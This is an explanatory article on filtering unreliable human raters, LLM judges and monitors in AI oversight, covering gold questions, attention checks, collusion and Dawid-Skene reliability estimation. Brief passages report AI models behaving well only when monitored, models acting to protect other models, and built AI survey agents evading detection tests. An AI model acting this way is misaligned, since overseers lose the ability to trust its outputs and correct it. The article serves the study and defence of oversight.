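# Filtering unreliable evaluators, monitors and sensors in AI oversight when the sources adapt

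## What is filtered, and what changes when sources adapt

People who train and supervise AI systems can rarely check everything those systems do. They rely on reports, such as a contractor's opinion that one answer is better than another, an automated alert about a suspicious action, or a software test result. Some of these reports are wrong because the people or devices behind them are careless, broken or dishonest. Overseers use various methods to find the wrong reports and limit the harm they do.

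A source is anything that supplies such reports, whether a person, a program or a sensor. A filter is a rule that scores sources or their reports and then keeps, down-weights or discards them. Overseers rely on reports, and so need to filter them, because the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, is usually unknown or hard to obtain.

### Where reports enter oversight

Human reports matter most visibly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant way of adjusting a language model to human preferences after its initial training on text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, raters compare or rank the model's answers. Second, the developer combines the verdicts where several raters judged the same answers. Third, the developer uses the combined labels to train a reward model, a second model that can score any answer. Fourth,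 reinforcement learning adjusts the language model toward answers that score well.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual mathematical model of raters' choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, a rater prefers A with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A leads by 2. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. A wrong label therefore shifts r, which in turn changes how a model trained on r answers prompts that no rater saw.

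The raters are mostly paid annotators in managed production systems, often crowdworkers or contractors, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox (2026) cites in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*.

An LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares AI outputs, can replace the rater in this pipeline at much lower cost. Developers also use judges to evaluate finished models. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to reporting how such judges work, describes correlation with human judgment as a popular way to validate a judge. Mistakes in the human labels can therefore carry over into the choice of judge. Monitors are automated tools that watch an AI system's behaviour and flag problems. Sensors and software tests supply the remaining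 reports. In mathematics and programming, for instance, a checker can run the code or compare the final answer and return 1 or 0 as the reward. Liu and colleagues describe such rewards as less noisy than preferences but narrow, since passing a test shows little about whether an answer is safe or helpful.

Bad reports are hard to spot once a model has been trained on them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted growing shares of the preference labels used to train reward models of 86 million to 2 billion parameters. The reward signal halved only when between one-sixth and one-third of the labels were wrong, but accuracy on pairs of answers, the standard measure of quality, barely changed. At 50% corruption, using the reward model to pick the best of several answers worked no better than picking at random, yet the scores it assigned to the chosen answers kept rising.

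### Test, threshold, action

In every filter, a test produces a score, a threshold turns the score into a verdict, and an action follows. When OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, its 2022 model trained with RLHF, the test was agreement with the company's researchers, the threshold was 75%, and the action was a "soft" rejection of people who fell below it. Coyne recounts that Anthropic's RLHF project of the same year applied no such test and banned only a few workers whose data were very poor. Its researchers hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work about as well as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

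Some methods weight a source's reports instead of simply accepting or rejecting them. They estimate a reliability score, which measures how often or how closely the source's reports match the truth, and use it to set the weight of each report. In one common version, which Liu and colleagues describe, the probability that a rater chooses A over B is σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where r is an option's estimated score and each rater has a separate β. A rater with β = 0 chooses either option with equal probability, so that rater's labels have no effect on the estimated scores. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a similar method that estimates the annotators' reliability and the hidden correct labels, and uses both to select robust preferences. The overseer can also keep the source and either retrain the annotators or have the work done again under clearer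 guidelines, two options that *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) lists alongside filtering the data. The harshest action is exclusion, which removes the source and usually its past reports too.

The choice of action can change the result a good deal. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dropped the annotators with the most inconsistent answers. This flipped the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The new verdicts are not necessarily better, because consistent annotators can still be wrong.

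Coyne argues that agreement with the designers is a sensible test if raters are there to apply the designers' judgments to new cases. But if they are there to represent the public, disagreement is part of what the developer set out to measure, and removing raters who disagree is false exclusion, the removal of sources whose reports were sound.

### Four kinds of bad source

A noisy source makes errors that serve no goal. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning an LLM judge with nothing altered changed 21.2% of its outcomes on individual prompts, although the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The two models being compared were almost evenly matched, and a less even pair would probably produce fewer changes. Honest people can be unreliable in the same way. When Wu secretly swapped raters' choices, the raters failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Such noise tends to cancel out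 across many reports. But if shared working conditions push many raters' errors in the same direction, hiring more raters does not help, even though each one works alone.

A faulty source has a defect that repeatedly produces the same error. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small program read an LLM judge's verdicts by searching for the word "CORRECT". Since "INCORRECT" contains that word, the program recorded every negative verdict as positive, and a small model appeared to answer 100% of a set of trivia questions correctly. The researchers caught the bug only because the figure was impossible and they had already read some of the model's wrong answers. A defect that turned 60% into 70% might have gone unnoticed. Physical instruments can fail in the same way. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant,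 2018) mentions wind measurements that come out too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument's designers allowed for.

Strategic sources choose their reports or their effort to serve their own aims, given how the overseer judges them. They may want to save effort, like the contractors who lost their jobs for letting AI do their rating, or to influence the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a constructed case in which one labeler disagrees strongly with all the others and exaggerates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody. Under one published training method, that labeler can make the model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. This is a theoretical worst case and doesn't show how often real labelers try this.

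An adversarial source is a strategic source that aims to corrupt the result. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) similarly distinguishes strategic subjects of automated decisions, who alter their features to get the decision they want, from an adversary, who alters every input to reduce accuracy as much as possible.

The same wrong report can come from a slip, a software error, random choice or sabotage. One contractor who had trained models for several AI companies told Cox of sometimes paying no attention and choosing at random, and at other times picking the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training. If such a person marks the worse of two answers as better, the cause can't be identified from the label alone, yet the right remedy depends on it. More raters would dilute a slip, but only a repair would fix a software error. Random choice calls for different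 incentives, and sabotage calls for a limit on how much any one person can affect.

A long record of an evaluator's choices helps somewhat in telling random choice from sabotage. On two-way comparisons, a random chooser is right about half the time, while someone who always picks the worse answer is almost always wrong. That pattern is easy to spot, and an overseer could reverse the labels. A saboteur who knows this will sometimes pick the better answer.

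### The assumption behind ordinary quality control

Ordinary quality control assumes that the process producing the errors does not depend on the filter. The assumption has two parts. A source errs at the same rate on checked and unchecked work of the same kind:

P(error | checked) = P(error | unchecked)

If the sources do not adapt, introducing, tightening or publishing the filter leaves both rates unchanged. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed that essentially all data-mining algorithms of the time assumed that their data would not change in response to the algorithm.

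Suppose an overseer mixes 200 gold questions (tasks whose answers the overseer already knows) into a rater's ordinary work, and the rater gets 190 right. Under the assumption that past accuracy on checks predicts accuracy on unchecked work, 95% is a good estimate of the rater's accuracy on everything else, give or take about 3 percentage points, and using 800 gold questions would halve that margin. Now suppose the rater can recognise the gold questions, answers them carefully and guesses on the rest. The rater still scores 95% on the gold questions but gets only 50% of the unchecked comparisons right. Adding more gold questions would narrow the margin of error without bringing the estimate any closer to 50%.

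Dalvi and colleagues used spam as their motivating example. Early spam filters worked well until spammers learned to add innocent words to their messages and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. When engineers adjusted the filters, the spammers found new tricks. In the paper's model, the spammer looks for the change that takes the least effort to get a message past the filter, and makes it only if a delivered message is worth more than that effort.

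Refitting a filter to fresh data is not enough when sources adapt to the filter. Methods for handling "concept drift" allow for data that change over time, but not for changes made in response to the filter itself. *Performative Prediction* (2020) represents this response by writing the data distribution as D(θ), where θ is the rule in force. An overseer who tests a new rule on data gathered under the old one is therefore measuring its accuracy on the wrong distribution. The overseer needs the rule that performs best after sources have responded to it.

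In the model, the filter also keeps some value against a source that adapts, because a spammer will not disguise a message so thoroughly that it no longer sells anything. Similarly, if a rater cannot tell gold questions from ordinary ones, the easiest way to pass may be to do the work. The rater's response to the filter can then help the overseer, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats gold questions as a way to get better work from annotators in the first place.

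How much real raters adapt is less certain than the theory suggests. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how a developer combines their labels. That is probably too strong for most paid raters, who have more at stake in their pay and hours than in what the model will say. But the people who run rating projects expect some adaptation. An internal document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers from telling raters why they suspect them of using AI: "It is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for."

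### Forms of adaptation

Sources can adapt to any step of a filter. A source can behave well only when it is being tested, like a rater who recognises gold questions. AI systems may do the same, so *Tatemae* (2026) recommends comparing a model's behaviour with and without signs of monitoring. If scores accumulate over time, a source can build a good record on tasks it does not care about, then use the resulting trust on a task it does care about.

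Many tests compare sources with one another. These tests are vulnerable to collusion, which is coordination among sources that the filter treats as independent. Colluding sources agree with each other, so they look reliable, and an honest source outside the group looks like the outlier. AI sources can collude too. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the AI models tested sometimes acted to protect another model.

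When a filter rejects reports that fall outside a threshold, a source can adapt by staying just inside the tolerated range. Each report then passes, and the damage comes from many small errors in the same direction. Exclusion applies only to an identity, so where new accounts are easy to create, an excluded source can return under another name with a clean record.

### Selection without intent

Sources that pass a filter can also look more reliable than they are when no source has reacted to it. Suppose every rater in a pool is 80% accurate, and an overseer gives each of them ten gold questions and keeps those who get at least nine right. About 38% pass by luck alone, with an average score of 93%, but their accuracy afterwards is still 80%. Selecting on an imperfect measure always selects for its error too. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the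 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. They distinguish it from adversarial Goodhart, in which an agent with different goals exploits the measure.

Repeated selection on test scores can make harmful traits that score well more common, even when no model is trying to deceive. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of AI models as bundles of "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value. Models that tested well were more likely to be copied into the next generation, and nothing in the simulation could plan or deceive. When test score and true value were unrelated, the expected share of beliefs that scored well but did harm was 25% at the start, and the share after selection was about 35%. In another version, a cluster of such beliefs made up 10% of the starting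 pool, and the final share was about 32%. Those two figures overstate the rise, because beliefs from the other clusters could also happen to score well and do harm. The simulation is abstract, and its numbers are not forecasts for real models.

Training an AI system against a reward model is selection of this kind on a very large scale. Liu and colleagues explain that optimisation moves the system toward answers that were rare or absent in the original comparisons, and favours those among them that the reward model overrates. The reward model's accuracy on past comparisons then stops predicting how well it judges new answers, just as a rater's accuracy on checks stops predicting the quality of their other ratings once they recognise the checks.

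A second round of testing can separate some of these cases. Raters who passed by luck will fall back to 80% on ten new gold questions. If a source does well on every recognisable test but badly on work that the overseer audits without warning, its errors depend on the filter. This pattern is good evidence of intent in a human rater, but an AI system could show it without any aim of its own, because training happened to favour it.

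## Testing sources with questions whose answers are known

In crowdsourcing, a company splits a large job into small tasks and pays many online workers to do them. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes gold questions, whose answers are already known, as the most common quality check in crowdsourcing.

Survey researchers use a related tool, the attention check, to find out whether respondents are reading the questions. The usual kind tells the respondent which option to pick. Trap questions ask about something so unlikely that anyone who says yes is probably not answering honestly. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) compares trap questions with two other ways of removing fake respondents, automated screening by a fraud-detection company and matching people to a voter file, and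 concludes that none of the three is an easy fix.

### Building the test

The overseer first needs questions with reliable answers, which usually means paying an expert to answer them. Checco and colleagues list what makes a good set. Each question should have one objective answer and look like the ordinary tasks, so that workers can't pick it out. The right answers should be spread evenly across the options, because workers who keep seeing the same right answer may start to expect it. Workers should rarely or never see the same question twice.

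The set should also be small, because the company pays an expert for each answer and then pays every worker who spends time on a question that adds nothing to the dataset. But with a small set, the same questions come up more often, which makes them easier to recognise.

The next step is to hide the questions among the ordinary work. By default, the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight first gave new workers a quiz of ten gold questions. It then gave them pages of ten tasks, nine ordinary and one gold, and never showed a worker the same gold question twice.

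Scoring is simple when each gold question has one right answer. The platform calculates the share that the worker got right and compares it with a pass mark. Figure Eight's default was 70%, over at least four gold questions, and workers who fell below it could not continue with the job.

### What a pass mark lets through

Suppose a rater answers ten gold questions, each a choice between two options, and needs eight right answers to pass. If the rater is right with probability p on each question, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

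P(pass) = Σ C(10, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(10−k), summed over k = 8, 9 and 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. A careful rater who is right 90% of the time passes with probability 0.93. Someone who guesses passes with probability 0.055. The test therefore removes about 95% of guessers, at the price of excluding 7% of the careful raters, who were merely unlucky.

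Suppose a guesser has a 50% chance of recognising each gold question, and answers the recognised ones as accurately as the careful rater does. The guesser's chance of being right on a gold question is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the chance of passing rises to 0.38. A guesser who recognises every gold question passes with probability 0.93, the same as the careful rater.

| Rater | Pass mark 7 | Pass mark 8 | Pass mark 9 |
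| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, right 90% of the time | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Guesses throughout | 0.17 | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Guesses, but recognises half the gold questions | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Guesses, but recognises all the gold questions | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

A higher pass mark admits fewer guessers but rejects more careful raters. At nine, almost no pure guessers pass, but a quarter of the careful raters fail. At seven, which corresponds to Figure Eight's default, one pure guesser in six passes.

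A longer test fails fewer careful raters and passes fewer guessers. With 100 gold questions and a pass mark of 80, careful raters pass more than 99.9% of the time and pure guessers almost never pass. A guesser who recognises half the gold questions passes about 2% of the time. Only a rater who recognises every gold question is unaffected by the extra length.

The effect on the data depends on how many applicants are guessers. If guessers make up 20% of applicants and recognise none of the gold questions, the ten-question test cuts their share to about 1.5% of those who pass. If they recognise half of them, their share is about 9%. If they recognise all of them, it stays at 20%, and the overseer pays for a test that changes only the number of raters.

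### Raters who anticipate the test

A rater who can't recognise the gold questions can still adapt by working just carefully enough to pass. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* analyses this with a principal-agent model from economics, in which a company (the principal) pays a rater (the agent) whose effort it cannot observe.

The rater chooses an effort level θ between 0 and 1. In one version of the model, the rater judges each comparison properly with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. On a gold question that every attentive person gets right, this rater is right with probability (1 + θ)/2, so an effort of 0.8 gives 90% accuracy. In another version, θ controls how strongly the rater's choices follow the real difference in quality between two answers.

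The company never sees θ, so it estimates θ from the rater's answers to n gold questions, choosing the value that makes those answers most probable. The rater receives a base wage, plus a bonus if the estimate reaches a threshold τ. The rater knows this rule and picks the θ that best balances expected pay against effort.

A rater who wants the bonus needs a comfortable margin above τ when there are few gold questions, because the estimate of θ is noisy. With more gold questions, the estimate gets closer to the true θ, and a rater well above τ will pass almost every time. That rater can reduce effort a little without much risk to the bonus, and benefits from reducing it further until the next small reduction would lose as much in expected bonus as it saves in work. That point moves closer to τ as the number of gold questions increases.

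The mathematics is easiest to follow when each gold question yields a score equal to θ plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. Let b be the value of the bonus to the rater and c the cost of one more unit of effort. A small increase in effort raises the expected bonus at the rate

b · √(n/2π) · e^(−n(θ−τ)²/2).

The rater stops easing off where this equals c, which gives a margin of

θ − τ = √( ln(n·b² / (2π·c²)) / n ).

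As n grows, this margin shrinks roughly like √(log n / n), and the rater's chance of failing falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). If the rater's effort did not depend on the test, the margin would stay fixed and the chance of failing would fall exponentially in n.

Suppose a bonus is worth five times as much to the rater as saving one unit of effort. With 100 gold questions, the rater keeps a margin of about 0.24 and fails 0.7% of the time. If the company uses 400 questions and the rater does not react, the chance of failing drops to about one in two million. A rater who reacts cuts the margin to 0.14 and fails 0.3% of the time.

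The paper proves that the slow rate holds for a broad class of such tests, and that in the worst case no bonus test that produces the desired effort can do better. The slow rate matters to the company because most people dislike risk, so a rater who sometimes loses the bonus despite doing the agreed work will want higher pay. More gold questions reduce that risk, but much more slowly than you would expect from ordinary statistics. If raters did not mind risk, a single gold question would be enough.

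The model's results for strategic raters are fairly encouraging. Since these raters end up just above the threshold τ, the company can get the effort it wants by setting τ slightly below that level. It can't expect effort beyond what the test rewards. The company could also drop the threshold and pay in proportion to the gold score. Its result would then approach the ideal at the faster rate of 1/n, but it would have less control over how much effort the rater chooses.

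All of this assumes that the rater can't tell gold questions from ordinary ones, and so puts the same effort into both.

### Choosing good gold questions

The model implies two criteria for gold questions. First, their answers should be certain. If attentive people split evenly over which of two answers is better, a rater who disagrees with the key may have thought carefully or guessed at random. Second, gold questions should resemble the ordinary questions in format and content, so that raters treat both alike.

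*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes using an existing reward model to find suitable questions, by selecting the pairs for which its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. Experts can then check the shortlist. For the tenth of pairs with the most confident predictions, the model agreed with the recorded preference more than 90% of the time on most of the paper's six preference datasets. The paper recommends using a few tens to a hundred such questions.

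The two criteria conflict because pairs with a very certain answer are usually easy, while much of the ordinary work is hard. A rater who skims may get every easy pair right and still do badly on close calls, so a score on easy pairs is better evidence of attention than of good judgment. Very easy pairs may also stand out as tests. But if the company included close calls, it would penalize careful raters for reasonable disagreement.

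The paper reports a test of its approach with 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform that supplies participants for online studies. Each participant saw nine pairs of AI answers to risky requests and chose the safer answer in each pair. Seven pairs were ordinary questions with fairly clear answers, and two were checks. Participants received £1, plus £0.50 if they got both checks right.

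Half the participants got two real gold questions that looked like the rest. The other half got the same two questions with an added line saying that this was an attention check and which option to select. Participants who passed the real gold questions scored 92.2% on the ordinary pairs, and those who failed scored 81.1%. With the instructed checks, those who passed scored 90.3% and those who failed scored 83.3%.

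Real gold questions separated better from worse raters by 11 points, and the obvious checks by 7. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the evidence is thin. With 45 people in each group and seven ordinary questions per person, the 4-point difference between the gaps could easily be chance. The experiment also measured how well the checks sort people, so it doesn't show that hidden gold questions made anyone work harder, which is what the model is about. With only two checks, a person guessing between two options would pass both a quarter of the time.

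### When workers share what they have seen

Workers can identify gold questions by their repetition, even when they look exactly like the other questions. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) pointed out this weakness in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, and their 2020 paper extends the work. They consider a job of 2,000 ordinary tasks and 100 gold questions under Figure Eight's default settings. The platform shows each ordinary task to three workers, but every worker has to answer gold questions drawn from the same 100. After 50 workers have each taken the quiz and completed one page, a gold question has appeared five or six times on average.

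A single worker can't spot gold questions by their repetition, because the platform never shows the same one to a worker twice. If a group of workers pools its observations, the questions that many members have seen are probably gold, and the group can find them without knowing any of the answers.

Workers share information with each other. Checco and colleagues mention web forums where people recommend tasks and discuss pay, and tools for rating the companies that post work. Neither is meant for cheating, but some exchanges are less innocent. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher found social networks where people trade advice on how to get into paid surveys.

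Checco and colleagues estimated how much damage a shared record could do by running simulations on the logs of two real jobs, in which workers had labelled sentences from political texts. The simulated workers answered carefully only when the system flagged a question as probably gold, and guessed otherwise. Their accuracy on gold questions stayed above the 70% pass mark throughout. In the first job, once the system had gathered enough observations, workers could finish in a fifth of the original time if either the share of gold questions or the number of workers per ordinary task was low. In the second, they saved about half the time and lost about 4% in accuracy.

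These simulations assume that every worker takes part. If only a tenth did, the record would fill too slowly to save them noticeable time. Sharing information is therefore a greater danger in a large, well-connected workforce than in a small pool of isolated workers.

A second experiment tested how workers would behave if they had such a system. In it, 244 workers from 46 countries read customer reviews of shoes and clothes and decided whether each mentioned a problem with size or fit. One group worked as usual, another saw a coloured box around every gold question, and a third saw unreliable flags that missed some gold questions.

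Workers with perfect flags spent more time on the gold questions but did not neglect the ordinary ones. After the first three pages, which gave them a chance to learn whether the flags were right, they got 92% of the ordinary questions right, compared with 64% for workers without flags. Total time per page did not differ significantly. Workers with unreliable flags behaved much like those without any.

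Checco and colleagues suggest that the flags relieved workers of the stress of hidden monitoring. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues say that showing workers which items are checks can be useful.

The size of the improvement may be overstated, though. In a pilot run, workers without flags got almost 90% of the ordinary questions right, so the 64% may reflect an unusually weak comparison group. The participants also knew that the flags came from the people who had posted the task, and might have behaved differently with a tool of their own. The finding that they did not neglect ordinary questions is more credible than the finding that they did much better on them. The first finding is evidence against assuming that everyone who can recognise a check will cheat, but the task was short and cheating would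 have saved little effort.

### Making checks harder to recognise

A larger gold set is the obvious defence, because each question then appears less often. Checco and colleagues modelled a simplified job with 100 gold questions. In their model, if gold questions made up more than 16% of the job and each worker completed about 30 tasks, a group of workers would recognise fewer than 20% of the gold questions by the time the job was a quarter done. But expert answers are expensive, and they estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of a job.

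New gold questions would be better still, because sources can't use repetition to spot a question that appears only once. Software can generate them from old ones, for example by changing details so that a known answer becomes wrong. The new versions must differ substantially from the originals, because sources that share a record of past questions can also match near-duplicates. Checco and colleagues call sufficiently different generated questions an ideal solution, but one that requires careful and costly design for each job.

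Changing how the platform picks gold questions is much cheaper. Instead of drawing at random, it can always show the question that workers have seen least. In the simulations this made no significant difference. Workers' accuracy changed by less than 2.5% and their time by a few seconds. This is because the average gold question appears equally often either way. If workers have to answer 1,000 gold questions in total from a set of 100, each appears ten times on average.

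Showing ordinary tasks to more workers also makes gold questions less conspicuous, but it raises costs and helped little in the simulations. Keeping the same workers for longer helps more. Each newcomer answers ten gold questions in the entrance quiz, so having a few workers stay for the whole job exposes the set less than having many workers who each stay briefly. Experienced workers also tend to do better work.

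Platforms can look for people who hurry through ordinary questions and slow down on gold ones. This catches some cheaters, but it can also wrongly exclude honest people who are quick or who take extra care when they suspect a check. Cheaters can hide the pattern by working on several tasks at once.

A stronger defence is to choose the checks after the work is done. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* mentions that a company can draw its test questions at random from the finished answers. An expert then answers the same questions, and the company compares the expert's answers with the rater's. The rater can't recognise the test questions while working, because nobody has chosen them yet. However, each check needs a new expert answer. Ten checks for each of 100 raters would take up to 1,000 expert answers, whereas a reusable set of 100 would serve everyone.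 A random draw will also include close calls, where disagreement with the expert is only weak evidence that the rater is unreliable.

### When the respondent is an AI system

Even hidden attention checks can fail when someone hands the whole questionnaire to an AI system. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that used OpenAI's o4-mini language model to take surveys as an invented person. The model received an age, income, education level and other traits, kept a record of its earlier answers, and followed about 500 words of general instructions with no guidance on particular questions.

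Westwood gave the program 20 attention checks from published research and repeated each one 300 times. It made ten mistakes in the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never answered yes to trap questions about whether it had walked on the moon or won the presidency. Westwood also tried tasks that are easy for a language model but nearly impossible for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution word for word. The program declined 97.7% of them, as an ordinary person would.

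The result is unsurprising. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed attention checks to find people who were careless or had misunderstood. Language models are good at reading and following instructions, so passing a check is no longer good evidence that a respondent is human, though failing one still suggests carelessness.

Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 biased AI respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents each. They were very close, so most other polls would be harder to change.

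When a company pays people to rate AI answers, a rater who secretly passes the work to a language model may score well on the questions with known answers. That score can be a fair estimate of accuracy on the other questions, since the model answers both kinds in the same way unless it recognises the checks, as AI models sometimes do. But the company wanted to know what people prefer, and it has instead collected the preferences of another model, whose errors it may then train into its own.

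Westwood's experiment does not show how common AI respondents are. Researchers at Prolific examined that question in a 2026 study funded by the company, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They used a detector that Prolific had built to spot automated behaviour during a survey. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that, in a trial, the detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and all 124 completed by people.

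The detector raised no false alarms in 124 cases and missed none of the 125 AI surveys, but with samples this small, the true rate of either error could still be as high as about 2.4%. The AI surveys also came from only five systems, with 25 from each. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to work on the study, objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome and that outsiders could not test the detector.

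*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The detector flagged 1% or fewer on every platform except Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, where it flagged 11% to 16%. The flagged answers on MTurk were so poor that they looked more like the output of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Differences in quality between human respondents on different platforms mattered several times more. These figures are a lower limit because they exclude any AI system the detector missed.

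Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that passing one survey is much easier than lasting in a panel, the pool of registered respondents from which a platform fills its surveys. A platform such as Prolific keeps a lasting identity for each member, checks devices, and compares behaviour across many surveys. An AI system would have to build a believable history and pass all those checks, and Westwood never tested whether one could. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is sound. However, it applies best to AI systems that operate accounts by themselves. If a real member with a real history opens a survey and lets an AI system fill it in, most identity checks won't detect it.

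*From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) describes such people, who want to earn a few dollars by having an AI system do their work. It comments on the best evidence so far, which comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues first gave 12 possible tests for AI to 211 people who took the survey in person, and so were certainly human. This showed which tests ordinary people fail. They kept five tests that almost none of these people failed but many AI systems did, including measurements of typing rhythm and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read.

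Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed at least one of the five tests. On seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at MTurk. Some of those respondents were probably humans who pasted text or looked up answers, so the figures are not a count of AI systems. Respondents also rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average was 2.33 on MTurk and about 0.86 among the people tested in person. After Zhang and colleagues removed everyone who had failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22.

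Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build AI systems that would escape detection. The tests caught all six systems built by people who knew nothing about the survey's contents. They never caught the system built by another expert, who had full knowledge of the tests and could practise on the survey. However, this expert did not attempt one of the five tests, a commercial bot detector. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers vary their tests and keep developing new ones, for much the same reason that a company should not keep reusing its gold questions.

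The undetected system took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that took people about eight, and each run cost $6.23 when the survey paid $1. Nobody would use it to earn money from surveys at those prices, but the gap between cost and pay will narrow as AI becomes cheaper, and it is already smaller for better-paid work. The cost also would not stop an adversarial source, which might consider a few hundred dollars a small price for changing the result.

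## Estimating reliability from agreement between sources

Gold questions cost money to prepare, and sources can learn to recognise them. An overseer can also estimate raters' reliability by comparing their answers to the same questions. Raters who are usually right will agree with each other more often than raters who guess, because guessers agree only by chance.

For yes/no questions, the calculation is short. Suppose rater i is right with probability a_i, whatever the true answer is, and raters make their mistakes independently. Raters i and j then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

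P(i and j agree) = a_i · a_j + (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j).

Let s_i = 2a_i − 1 be the rater's skill, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The formula then becomes

2 · P(i and j agree) − 1 = s_i · s_j.

Suppose raters A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products of each pair's skills are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of A's skill, 0.64, so A's skill is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C, and none of them requires the overseer to know any correct answers.

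The same agreement rates would arise if A were right 10% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The overseer can rule out this second solution by assuming that raters do better than chance on average, as Kleindessner and Awasthi explain in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (2018).

### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard method for estimating reliability from agreement comes from work on medical records. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate individual observers' error rates when the patient's true response is unknown.

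In their model, each item has a true label that nobody sees. Each rater has an error table, which gives the probability of every possible answer for each true label. The raters' answers are independent given the true label, so one rater's mistake doesn't make another rater's mistake more likely.

An error table is more informative than a single accuracy figure. For example, a rater might flag 95% of harmful AI responses but also 30% of harmless ones. A flag is then weak evidence of harm, because the rater is only about three times as likely to flag a harmful response as a harmless one. The absence of a flag is strong evidence that a response is harmless, because the rater is 14 times as likely to leave a harmless response unflagged as a harmful one.

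Let π_t be the share of items whose true label is t, and let C_j(t, y) be the probability that rater j answers y when the true label is t. Once the raters have given their answers y_j, the probability that the item's true label is t is proportional to

π_t · ∏_j C_j(t, y_j).

The overseer needs the error tables to work out the labels, and the labels to work out the error tables. Dawid and Skene's solution is an algorithm called expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between the two:

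1. Guess the label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as correct, and count how often each rater gave each answer. This produces the error tables.
3. Use the error tables to recalculate how probable each label is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

On yes/no questions where each rater is equally accurate whether the correct answer is yes or no, step 3 is a weighted vote in which a rater with accuracy a has weight ln(a/(1 − a)). A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.4. If one 90% rater says yes and two 60% raters say no, the weighted vote chooses yes, with an 80% probability that yes is correct, while a majority vote would choose no.

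EM can settle on a poor solution if its starting estimates are bad. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) gives a better starting point and proves that one round of EM then achieves the best possible error rate. The proof holds only if the model is correct. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the model's key assumption as raters being independent given the truth. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) notes that when the model is wrong, its estimates can lose more accuracy than a simple majority vote would.

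### Reliability estimates in preference training

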